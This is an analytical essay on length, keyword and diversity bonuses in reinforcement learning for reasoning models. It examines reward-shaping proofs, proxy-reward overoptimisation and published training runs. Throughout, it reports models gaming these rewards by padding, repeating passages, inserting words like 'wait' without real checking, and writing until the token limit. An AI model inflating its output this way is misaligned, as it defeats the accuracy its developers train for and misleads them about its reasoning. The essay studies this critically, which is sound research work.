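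*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that an added reward that isn't potential-based may favour a policy that is worse under the original reward, unless the designer knows more about the task. Plain length and creativity bonuses aren't potential-based, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same when they are added.

Tasks that end need an extra condition, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out. Adding up F over N steps, with each step discounted, makes all the potentials in the middle cancel. What remains is

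γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting state s_0 is the problem itself, so Φ(s_0) is the same for every response and doesn't affect which one training favours. But s_N is the finished response, and Φ(s_N) can differ between responses. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The shaped totals are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the ending with no reward scores higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of every final state to zero prevents this.

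Ng and colleagues ruled out shaping rewards for actions taken after reaching the goal, but Grześ points out that they did not consider the potential of the goal itself. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. That only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can also differ in potential.

When the condition holds and every finished response has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards for any response add up to −Φ(s_0), which is the same for the whole group. GRPO scores complete responses and subtracts the group mean, so the bonus cancels out of the advantages. A method that assigns rewards token by token, such as PPO, could still benefit, because the shaping rewards can indicate progress before the model reaches an answer. Any bonus that makes one finished response score higher than another violates the condition.

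#### The invariance claim for DIVER

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, claim that the theorem covers a creativity bonus. Their method, DIVER, adds to GRPO a bonus for responses that differ from the others in their group, either in wording or in the formulas they contain. They warn that adding a diversity score directly can mislead training. To avoid this, they use diversity as the potential, so each token earns γd(s′) − d(s), where d(s) and d(s′) are the diversity of the text before and after the token. They state a theorem that the same policies are best with and without the bonus.

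The condition that the final-state term must be zero does not hold. Hu and colleagues set the diversity of the problem alone to zero and add up the terms for each step of a response of T tokens. The total is γ^T times the diversity of the finished response, which is the final-state term. When γ = 1, this total is exactly the direct diversity bonus they had warned against. They present this as an advantage because the software only has to measure the diversity of complete responses.

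The proof goes wrong at the last token. It subtracts λd(s) from the value of each action, where λ is the weight of the bonus and the value is the total reward the learner can expect from then on. After the last token there is no more reward to come, so the remaining value is 0 with or without the bonus. The subtraction is therefore valid there only if d is 0 for finished responses. Requiring this would make the theorem hold, but it would also make the total bonus 0 for every response.

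A diversity bonus can make training favour a less accurate approach. Hu and colleagues multiply diversity by a weight, λ, which they set to 0.1. Suppose one approach to a problem is right 60% of the time and has a diversity of 0.1, while another is right 56% of the time and has a diversity of 0.6. If every response earns the bonus, the first approach scores 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.61 and the second scores 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so training favours the second.

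Half of the claim can still hold, but because DIVER's bonus is small rather than because of the theorem. DIVER caps the diversity score at 0.65, so the bonus is never more than 0.065, while a correct answer earns 1. A model that could choose any response would therefore still choose a correct one. The converse theorem allows for this because the size of the bonus is extra information about the task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. The other half of the claim still fails, because an ordinary correct answer that used to be among the best now scores below an unusual one. Real models also cannot simply choose to be correct. They learn approaches that succeed some of the time, and the bonus can make one approach score higher than another that is up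 to 6.5 percentage points more accurate. DIVER's protection against this comes from its other safeguards, chiefly a rule that gives the bonus only to correct answers, and not from the theorem.

### Why accuracy can rise before it falls

The break-even condition compares two ways of writing, so it doesn't explain why accuracy often improves for a while before it drops. Karwowski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They describe a policy by a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. Each number is a count of how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its expected value rises fastest. The lists that some policy can achieve form a solid shape with flat faces.

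Training on a proxy starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. Moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

A simplified example with two axes, accuracy and bonus, shows how training changes direction. Suppose α is 0.6 and the model's best achievable results satisfy accuracy + (bonus / 2) = 0.8. Training starts at an accuracy of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.2.

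| Stage | Accuracy | Bonus | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Path reaches the limit | 60% | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| End of training | 30% | 1.0 | 0.58 |

On the first leg, the model improves both its accuracy and its bonus. On the second, it moves along the limit, where each extra 0.1 of bonus lowers accuracy by 5 points. Training still favours this change because the extra bonus adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the composite reward, while the lost accuracy subtracts 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. By the end of the second leg, the model has lost all the accuracy it gained on the first, even though the composite reward rose throughout.

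The composite reward does climb much more slowly after the turn, and Karwowski and colleagues built a stopping rule on this. The trainer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at the first step where

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × |R|

with |R| the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example, θ is about 34° and |R| about 0.72, so the threshold is 0.40. The composite reward rises by 0.72 per unit of distance on the first leg and by 0.09 on the second, so the rule stops training at the turn, with accuracy at 60%.

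In the simulations, each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a second, randomly chosen one, the same form as a composite reward. With the correct angle, the rule prevented a drop in the true reward in every case. But it can stop training too early, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the trainer's bound on the angle is too small.

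The rule is hard to apply to a reasoning model because it requires the distance between policies, and a language model's states would include every possible piece of text. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from samples, but warn that this may take a lot of computation and be noisy. They designed the rule for cases where nobody can measure the true reward during training. With a verifier and held-out problems, a trainer can instead track accuracy and keep the checkpoint where it peaks.

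Early stopping would not remove the weaker form of the distortion. In the example, training on correctness alone could reach 80% accuracy with a bonus of 0, so stopping at 60% would still leave the model 20 points short.

That comparison leaves out one way a bonus might help. The simulations computed good policies from full knowledge of the rewards, and the example likewise assumes that the direction that improves accuracy is always known during training. A real model learns only from its own attempts, and a bonus might help when they all fail.

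## Does longer reasoning make answers more correct?

When every attempt at a problem fails, a length bonus can help only if longer attempts would be more likely to succeed. Ye and colleagues argued that they would be, and their argument rests on three premises:

- More intermediate steps give a model more computing power.
- Harder problems need more steps.
- Paying a model to write more steps makes it write useful ones.

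The first premise comes from two theoretical papers. Ye and colleagues cited one of them when they called longer responses "not sufficient but necessary" for better reasoning.

### More steps, more computing power

Language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but when each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do. A chain of thought lets the model do more steps, because each new token can build on the ones it has already written.

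Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a model must work out their final order after a list of 100 swaps. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for lists of every length if it has to answer immediately. If it writes down the order after each swap, each step is easy.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, for an input of n tokens, a number of steps that grows like the logarithm of n adds little to what a transformer can solve. About n steps are enough for the cups, and for anything else that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in n steps. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, the usual definition of what a computer can solve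 efficiently.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with T chain-of-thought steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Three of these, including a reordering task like the cups, seem to require serial calculation. Fairly shallow networks solved these three with a chain of thought, but without it the tasks needed a very deep network or weren't solved at all. The fourth task, modular addition, splits into parallel parts, and a single layer could handle its simplest form without a chain of thought.

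The theorems concern what a transformer can do with the right weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that they don't imply that training will find those weights. The calculations in the proofs also use every token. For the cups, each token records the current order, and once the model has written the order after the last swap, another hundred tokens add nothing. The theorems make length necessary only for problems with long serial calculations, and they don't give a token count for a particular competition question. The first premise is true, but it describes what a model could do with more tokens.

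### Whether harder problems need more steps

Longer reasoning tends to make answers more correct when a problem is hard because the calculation is long. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites proofs that several standard algorithmic problems require a minimum amount of chain of thought. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared prompts and found that, in practice too, a model solved a question only if its reasoning exceeded a certain number of tokens.

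*Critical Thinking* (2025) used tasks that a simple state machine can solve, so the steps each task takes can be counted. The best reasoning length closely followed that count, and accuracy dropped when reasoning ran longer. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length for a 7-billion-parameter model rose steadily from school word problems through five levels of competition maths. But within each model family, larger models did best with shorter reasoning. The right length therefore depends on both the problem and the model, but a bonus that grows with every token rewards longer reasoning regardless of either.

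Other problems are hard because they need an unusual idea. Ye and colleagues had these in mind when they assumed that common approaches fail on hard problems, so the model needs more text to search through others. The evidence here is more mixed. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), many problems that drew long responses were ones several models could solve with little or no written reasoning. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports that models tend to write short, wrong answers on extremely hard problems. A length bonus might fix this if the models are stopping too early, but not if they are unable to solve the problems.

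In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models on two maths benchmarks to see which questions are sensitive to response length. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the model's correct responses and fell for much shorter or longer ones. Accuracy was low at every length on harder questions and high at nearly every length on easier ones.

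This is partly arithmetic, since accuracy has little room to fall on a question that a model solves 10% of the time. The analysis also left out every question that a model never solved, because it measured length relative to the correct responses. For the smallest model, this removed 25 of the 500 questions in MATH-500. Designers most want a length bonus to help on these questions, but the analysis can't show whether it would.

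*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that longer reasoning can help. It describes a trillion-parameter model trained to reason at three levels of effort, which the user selects with an instruction. The table shows the model's pass@1, in per cent, on three sets of competition problems.

| Effort | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
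|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 72.7 |

Raising effort from low to medium added 17 to 22 points. Raising it from medium to high made responses about two and a half times as long but added only 0.6 to 4.3 points. Length may not explain all of the difference, because the low setting had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, which probably cut off some responses, and the team trained each setting on problems of a different difficulty. Still, longer reasoning does seem to make answers more correct on problems a model is able to solve, though the gains shrink quickly.

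### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that correct responses were shorter on average than incorrect ones, the opposite of what we might expect if longer reasoning made answers more correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right on MATH-500 and 11,519 when it was wrong. Phi-4, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged 529 when right and 1,107 when wrong.

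These averages pool all the problems, so they don't show that length causes errors. Hard problems produce both long responses and wrong answers. Suppose a model always writes 3,000 tokens on an easy problem and gets it right 90% of the time, and always writes 12,000 on a hard one and gets it right 20% of the time. Over equal numbers of attempts, its correct responses average about 4,600 tokens and its wrong ones 11,000, even though all its responses to a given problem are the same length. The hard problem might need all 12,000 tokens, in which case shorter responses to it would never be correct.

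The relationship between response length and accuracy also varies between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MATH-500 was 93.3% at its best length but 44.4% for the longest tenth of its responses, while Qwen3's accuracy hardly changed with length.

Comparing responses to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this for several models, excluding unfinished responses. On maths benchmarks, the shortest response to each question was on average 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a random one. Across all the benchmarks, the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that very short responses can also do badly. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), accuracy on several AIME problems rose with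 length, peaked and then fell.

Even a comparison of responses to the same problem doesn't prove that extra tokens make answers less accurate. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that the long ones typically contained an early mistake, such as a wrong method. The mistake makes the response both longer and less likely to be right. When the model continued from the opening part of a misguided response, it was less accurate than when it started again, and the gap grew with the length of the opening. Starting again might therefore produce a correct answer, but cutting the response short would not.

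*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared responses that follow the same plan and differ only in how fully they write it out. In ordinary samples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. With the plan held fixed, the relationship nearly disappeared. In one group of DeepSeek models, however, the longer responses were about 3 points more accurate. The paper attributes this to what the extra tokens did, since their number alone made no difference elsewhere.

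*Thinking Past the Answer* checked the answer at successive points in each response and found that models often reached the right one and then changed to a wrong one. Stopping each response at its first correct answer would have scored higher than letting it finish. But that comparison uses the answer key to choose when to stop, so even a model whose answer changed at random would score higher.

### What training does to length

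Third, Ye and colleagues expected the bonus to keep the model exploring during training until a long attempt succeeded and earned the full reward. But training can also lengthen responses for reasons unrelated to solving problems.

Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned the same reward of −0.5. The responses grew longer anyway. Their explanation is that PPO averages the loss over a response's tokens, while a setting called λ, when it is below 1, concentrates the effect of the final reward on the last tokens. The average loss for a response of T tokens is then roughly proportional to

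−R / (T(1 − λ))

R is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. With λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token response, so a long failure is penalized less per token than a short one. When R is positive, training favors the shorter response.

Training with GRPO on four problems that the model couldn't solve had the opposite effect. Every advantage was 0, so only the KL penalty remained, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

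Fatemi and colleagues then used PPO to train two models on eight problems from the MATH dataset, without penalising length. The smaller model's responses on MATH-500 shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965. The researchers describe accuracy as stable, but it fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points in all six comparisons on maths benchmarks, so most of the tokens were unnecessary but some apparently helped.

In the first stage of *Ring-Zero*, responses grew longer throughout training without a length bonus, even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly. In a test on a smaller model, doubling the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average response length but added little reward. Tang and colleagues call this "length inertia" and treat it as a flaw in standard reinforcement learning. But they had deliberately encouraged length by summing the loss over all tokens without dividing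 by response length. When they divided the loss by response length, responses stayed the same length. They still considered the undivided loss essential at the start of training, when the base model rarely wrote out its reasoning.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* makes a more controlled comparison between several versions of each of three models, which differ mainly in how strongly training penalised length. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a version that averaged about 6,600 tokens scored 24.7% on AIME 2024, while the version with no penalty averaged more than 12,000 and scored 19.5%. That gap is only about one and a half problems on a 30-problem exam, but accuracy also peaked at a middle length on many of the other benchmarks, including programming ones. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, as its version with no penalty matched or slightly beat the best of the others.

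The study shows that ordinary training can already make responses longer than the best length. It doesn't directly test a length bonus, since none of these versions received one, but a bonus would lengthen responses further.

The longer versions' one advantage was in majority voting, which takes the most common answer among several samples. Voting got more problems right with longer responses, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen. Suppose a model with short responses solves one problem 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and always makes the same mistake when it fails the second. Its average accuracy is 60%, and voting gets only the first problem right. A second model, with longer responses, solves them 60% and 45% of the time, and its errors are scattered over many answers. Its average accuracy is 52.5%, but voting gets both problems right. A designer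 who can sample many answers may therefore prefer longer responses than one who needs a single answer.

*Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (2025) offers the best support for rewarding length. It compared training data in which the reasoning ranged from about 1,500 to 12,000 tokens on equally difficult problems, and concluded that length mattered more to performance than difficulty did. But it recommends adding length by breaking problems into parts or joining several together, which gives the model more real work to do. A length bonus rewards padding as much as real work. When He and colleagues rewarded length directly, later responses became more repetitive and fewer of them reached an answer.

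### Rewarding length only where it helps

He and colleagues designed a reward that first checks whether longer responses to a question are more accurate. They call the method Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE). It samples 16 responses, sorts them by length and compares the accuracy of the longer eight with that of the shorter eight. Each response then earns

r = y + d × L / L_max

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the response's length and L_max is the token limit of 6,144. The direction d is +1 if the longer half was more accurate, −1 if the shorter half was, and 0 if they tied.

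When all 16 responses are wrong, the halves tie at zero correct, so length earns no bonus. This prevents the bonus from determining by itself which wrong answers GRPO reinforces, but it also means that CARE can't help with problems on which every attempt fails.

The direction is noisy. If 8 of the 16 responses are correct and length is irrelevant, the halves still differ in their number of correct responses 62% of the time by chance. With an odd number of correct responses, the halves can't tie, so a single correct response is enough to set the direction. The length term is also large. When d is +1, an extra 1,536 tokens, a quarter of the limit, adds as much reward as a 25-point rise in accuracy, although He and colleagues describe the term as secondary to correctness.

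CARE did better than an outcome-only run in the experiments. The table shows mean pass@1 over four maths benchmarks, in per cent, with average token counts in brackets.

| Model | Outcome-only run | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.18 (9,049) | 43.82 (8,154) |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.76 (7,767) | 57.38 (6,907) |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.62 (8,371) | 59.62 (7,707) |

CARE's reward could favour either longer or shorter responses, but overall it made them 8% to 11% shorter than in the outcome-only run. The main comparison doesn't include a version of CARE that favours only shorter responses, so we can't tell from it whether rewarding longer responses on some questions contributed to the gain.

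The first two premises hold, within limits, but the third does not. Longer reasoning helps when the extra tokens do necessary work, but a reward for length alone doesn't measure whether they do. A length bonus is most likely to help a model that stops too early, such as a base model that rarely writes out its reasoning, and least likely to help one that ordinary training has already taken past the length at which it is most accurate.

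## What happened when longer answers were rewarded

Between February and May 2025, four research groups trained models with rewards that depended on response length. Some of the models solved more problems afterwards, while others wrote until they hit the token limit and gave no answer. Much of the difference came from how the reward scored responses near that limit. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero*.

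### New habits, and three more problems solved

In February 2025, Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems twice, once rewarding only correctness and once adding their length bonus. Without the bonus, responses didn't get longer and the model showed no new behaviours. With it, responses got longer, and the model began to check its work, return to earlier steps and try other methods. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses got longer on maths problems without a bonus, but on programming problems only with one.

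The researchers used response length to measure how much a model searches for a solution, but a length bonus raises length by design. They illustrated the new habits with sample responses but did not report how often they appeared. They also did not report accuracy in this comparison, saying only that the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with the bonus was still "suboptimal".

The accuracy result for the length bonus comes from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on 918 AIME problems from 1983 to 2003. Its score on the 2024 exam rose from 13.3% to 23.3% (from 4 to 7 of 30 problems), and its score on MATH-500 rose from 81.6% to 83.2% (8 more of 500 problems). Three extra AIME problems are weak evidence, because when two equally good models differ on three problems, the same model will get all three right a quarter of the time.

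Ye and colleagues give no accuracy for an outcome-only run of this model, so the whole gain could have come from ordinary training on past exams. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model, the Qwen2.5-32B base model, with no reward for length. Its accuracy on the same exam rose by more, from 2.1% to 37.1%, and its responses still grew longer. Comparing the two runs is not a fair test of the bonus, because Chen's group used 90,000 problems and a token limit that rose to 20,000, while Ye's group used 918 problems and a limit of 4,096. But Chen's result shows that a ten-point gain doesn't require a bonus.

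Ye and colleagues also compared their trained model with majority voting over about eight answers from the untrained one. Voting solved six problems (20%), one fewer than the trained model.

### What the extra steps contained

The sample responses give some idea of what the bonus rewarded. Two of them answer the earlier question about the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The outcome-only model answered 2/9. It left out 0 as a possible tens digit, so it counted 81 numbers instead of 90, and then counted only 4 and 8 as tens digits that work. The model trained with the length bonus listed all ten endings from 00 to 90, found that five are multiples of 4, and reached the correct answer of 1/2 by step 7 but continued to step 23.

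Writing out the ten endings helped the model avoid both of the other model's mistakes, but the 16 steps after the answer were not useful. Step 8 states that exactly one of the ten endings is divisible by 4, and step 9 confirms this, although the model had just listed five. Step 18 states that the tens digit has no effect on divisibility, although it is the only digit that matters here. Ye and colleagues describe the response as three approaches that reach the same answer, but a real check would have caught these contradictions. The answer stayed the same because the model kept returning to its original count.

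Their main example of backtracking has a similar weakness. In a rectangle ABCD with AB = 100, E is the midpoint of AD, and the lines AC and BE are perpendicular. The model has to find the greatest whole number less than AD. By step 28 it had concluded that AD is zero, noticed that this was impossible and gone back, as the designers hoped it would. It then assumed, without giving a reason, that BE equals AB/√2, or about 71, when it is about 122. The model still reached the correct answer of 141, because the false value happened to cancel an earlier mistake of treating AB as the longest side of triangle ABE.

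In a third example, the model spotted an error, replaced it with a different one, and then repeated the wrong calculation to confirm an answer of 33 instead of the correct 22. The researchers acknowledge that the self-correction failed.

The three chosen examples show that a response can contain all the phrases of checking without checking anything, but they can't show how often the checking was real. Ye and colleagues also report that "in many cases" models learned to raise the length bonus by repeating themselves, even though going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added only 0.05 to the composite reward. This repetition was one reason they also tried a creativity judge.

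### Rewards that pay until the limit

Chen and colleagues, who published in March 2025 as part of a project called STILL, gave length much more weight. Their reward was

R = L / L_max + c

where L is the response length, L_max is the maximum length of the context window, and c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never more than 0, so every correct answer outscores every wrong one.

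That ordering does not protect accuracy, because a model can't guarantee a correct answer. Filling the window adds 1 to the reward, while a drop of Δp in accuracy lowers the average reward by 2Δp, since a wrong answer scores 2 less than a correct one. Going from a very short response to one that almost fills the window therefore raises the average reward unless accuracy falls by more than 50 percentage points. A model that is right 60% of the time while using 20% of the window gets an average reward of 0.4. If it uses 90% of the window and is right only 30% of the time, it gets 0.5.

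The incentive is again worse on hard problems. Suppose a response that reaches the limit counts as wrong but keeps its length term, as the formula implies. It earns −1 + 1 = 0. An attempt that uses a quarter of the window earns less than 0 on average if its chance of success is below 37.5%, so the model does better by writing until it runs out of space.

Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of encouraging longer responses without adding a reward term. They had found that correct responses were much shorter on average than wrong ones, and worried that ordinary training would teach the model to write less.

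- Question selection kept only the questions whose correct responses were longer on average than the wrong ones.
- Response selection trained on the longest correct response and the shortest wrong one, provided the correct one was longer.
- Masking left out every response that hit the limit, so the model was no longer penalised for overrunning.

Selecting training questions or responses by length can turn an ordinary correctness reward into a hidden length bonus. Even if length has nothing to do with correctness, the correct responses will be longer on average for about half of the questions by chance. If training uses only those questions, longer responses will seem better. Selecting responses has a stronger effect. With four correct and four wrong responses, the longest correct one is longer than the shortest wrong one in 69 out of 70 random orderings, so a model trained on that pair would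 see a longer correct response and a shorter wrong one on almost every question.

Responses grew longer under every method, fastest with the length reward and least with masking. Accuracy also fell under every method, and the completion rate dropped as responses grew. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to the unanswered questions. They conclude that longer responses result from improvement rather than cause it.

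The direction of these results is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper plots accuracy on the training problems without giving figures for how much it fell. Its discussion section also describes accuracy in some runs as stagnant, which is milder than a fall.

A second group, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), reproduced the failure in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* when they reran the length reward with a limit of 3,072 tokens. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were hitting the limit, so at most 47.1% could have been correct. Benchmark accuracy also dropped sharply. The low limit probably made the failure happen sooner. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correctness alone, responses got shorter and accuracy rose. Together, these runs nearly meet the full definition of a Goodhart distortion, but the group plotted only length, truncation and accuracy for the rerun, not the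 composite reward.

### Why a reward for words such as "wait" did less harm

One of the methods that Chen and colleagues tried was an exception. It rewarded words that often accompany checking or a change of approach:

R = min(A, 20) / 20 + c

Here A is the number of times the response contains "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively". Responses also got longer under this reward, but accuracy did not fall as it did with the other rewards.

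The full keyword bonus is 1, the same as for filling the window, so it is also worth 50 points of accuracy. But a model needs only 20 keywords to earn all of it, which leaves room for an answer. Once every response contains 20 keywords, they all earn the same bonus, so it no longer affects which response training favours. How many of those 50 points a model loses depends on whether earning the bonus interferes with solving the problem.

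Chen and colleagues attribute the exception to the reward encouraging reasoning actions rather than length itself, but their results don't show that the model reasoned any better. They set the cap to keep the model from learning only to produce the keywords, but a model can reach the cap of 20 without verifying anything.

Accuracy can also rise without the model using these words more often. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (February 2025), Yeo, Tong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a reward for correct answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" did not become significantly more common.

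Rewards for content can also lengthen responses. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about sound recordings. A judge model scored each response against a list of criteria, and responses that met more criteria earned a higher bonus. Longer reasoning can meet more criteria, so the researchers expected the model to pad its responses with redundant or invented reasoning. To prevent this, they added a reward term that falls steadily as responses get longer, and they report that response length stabilized.

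### A reward that penalises overrunning

A model's responses can outgrow the token limit even without a bonus. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long responses from a stronger reasoning model, then trained each with PPO, using only a reward of 1 for each correct answer. In both runs, responses grew past the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to near zero.

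The researchers designed a length-dependent reward to prevent this. They wanted short correct answers to score higher than long correct ones, so that the model wouldn't waste tokens. They wanted long wrong answers to score higher than short wrong ones, so that the model would keep trying when it was stuck. Their cosine reward moves smoothly between a value r_0 at zero length and a value r_L at the limit:

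R(L) = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

In the main runs, the reward for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1 as length increased, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A response that hit the length limit got −10. The paper's formula swaps r_0 and r_L relative to its own definitions.

| Length as a share of the limit | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
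| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| At the limit | −10 | −10 |

This is a very large length bonus for wrong answers. If accuracy doesn't depend on length, longer responses earn more on every problem the model solves less than 10/11 (about 91%) of the time. A model that solves a problem less than 68% of the time with responses a quarter of the length limit would even earn more on average by writing three times as much and always being wrong.

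With the cosine reward, response length and training accuracy were much steadier than in the outcome-only run, and Llama did better on held-out benchmarks. With a repetition penalty added, the fine-tuned Qwen model went from 84.0% to 85.9% on MATH-500 and from 24.4% to 26.9% on AIME 2024. This is probably because the penalty for hitting the length limit removed the fault that had ruined the outcome-only runs. Qwen's outcome-only run collapsed, so the paper reports no scores for it. A stricter control would have used the best checkpoint from before the collapse, or an outcome-only run with the same penalty for hitting the length limit. Without one, we can't tell whether rewarding longer wrong answers helped.

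#### Changing the settings

Yeo and colleagues then favored longer correct answers instead of shorter ones. A correct answer earned 0 at zero length and 10 at the length limit, while a wrong answer earned 0 at any length. Response length increased "explosively", they wrote, and performance on held-out tasks got somewhat worse because the model became less able to stop before the limit.

A correct answer earned a reward of 1.46 at a quarter of the length limit and 8.54 at three quarters. A model could therefore move from the shorter length to the longer one, drop from 60% accuracy to just over 10%, and still earn slightly more on average. Although only correct answers received the bonus, it still favored length far too much over accuracy. This version also removed the penalty for exceeding the limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the growth in length came from each change.

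Responses also got longer when the reward for a correct answer was smaller relative to the penalty for a wrong one. The researchers interpret this as a kind of learned risk aversion. With a smaller reward, the model needs to be more certain before it stops. At a quarter of the limit, for example, the penalty for a wrong answer is 8.54. If the reward for a correct answer there is about 9.85, answering has a positive expected reward when the chance of being right is above 46%. That threshold rises to 59% with a reward of 5.85 and to 82% with a reward of 1.85.

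With the same number of training samples, a model with a window of about 8,000 tokens did better than models with windows of 4,000 or 16,000. The researchers suggest that models need more training to make use of a larger window.

### Padding and the repetition penalty

With enough training, the cosine reward failed in a different way. The Llama model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, which raised its reward for wrong answers without bringing it closer to a right one. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The bonus for longer wrong answers was meant to keep the model working on problems it couldn't yet solve, but the model could get the same bonus by repeating itself.

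Xin and colleagues give an example of such padding from a model trained with a different length reward. In the problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and each is paid per dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali added 4x dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali, where x is not zero. The correct answer is x = 5. The model wrongly set the ratio equal to the original 16 to 12 and got x = 0. It wrote that the problem ruled this out and that it would solve the equation again step by step, but it repeated the same lines with the same result, then did so again.

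Yeo and colleagues responded with a repetition penalty. A program checks whether each run of 40 consecutive tokens has already appeared in the response, and if it has, each token in the later copy gets a reward of −0.05. Copying a 200-token passage once therefore lowers the total reward by 10, as much as the whole range of the cosine reward for wrong answers.

PPO can assign rewards to individual tokens, so the penalty falls where the repetition happens. A single deduction at the end of a response would not indicate which part had caused it. The researchers also gave the penalty its own discount factor, so that it mainly affects the tokens shortly before and during the repetition. The table shows results from three shorter runs with different discount factors for the penalty and a discount factor of 1 for correctness.

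| Llama-3.1-8B model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% |
| Penalty discount 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% |
| Penalty discount 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% |
| Penalty discount 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% |

All three runs used the penalty, so the table shows only how best to apply it. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty to the cosine reward improved held-out accuracy and shortened responses, which suggests that the removed text had contributed little to accuracy.

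The penalty applies only to exact copies of at least 40 tokens, so a model could avoid it by changing one word in every few lines. It can also be too small. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for even an endless repetition, discounted to its first token, is at most 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, while stretching a wrong answer from a quarter to three quarters of the length limit adds about 7 to the reward. Repetition can therefore still increase the reward on a problem that the model is likely to get wrong. This agrees with Yeo and colleagues' observation that lower training accuracy led to more padding and called for a stronger penalty.

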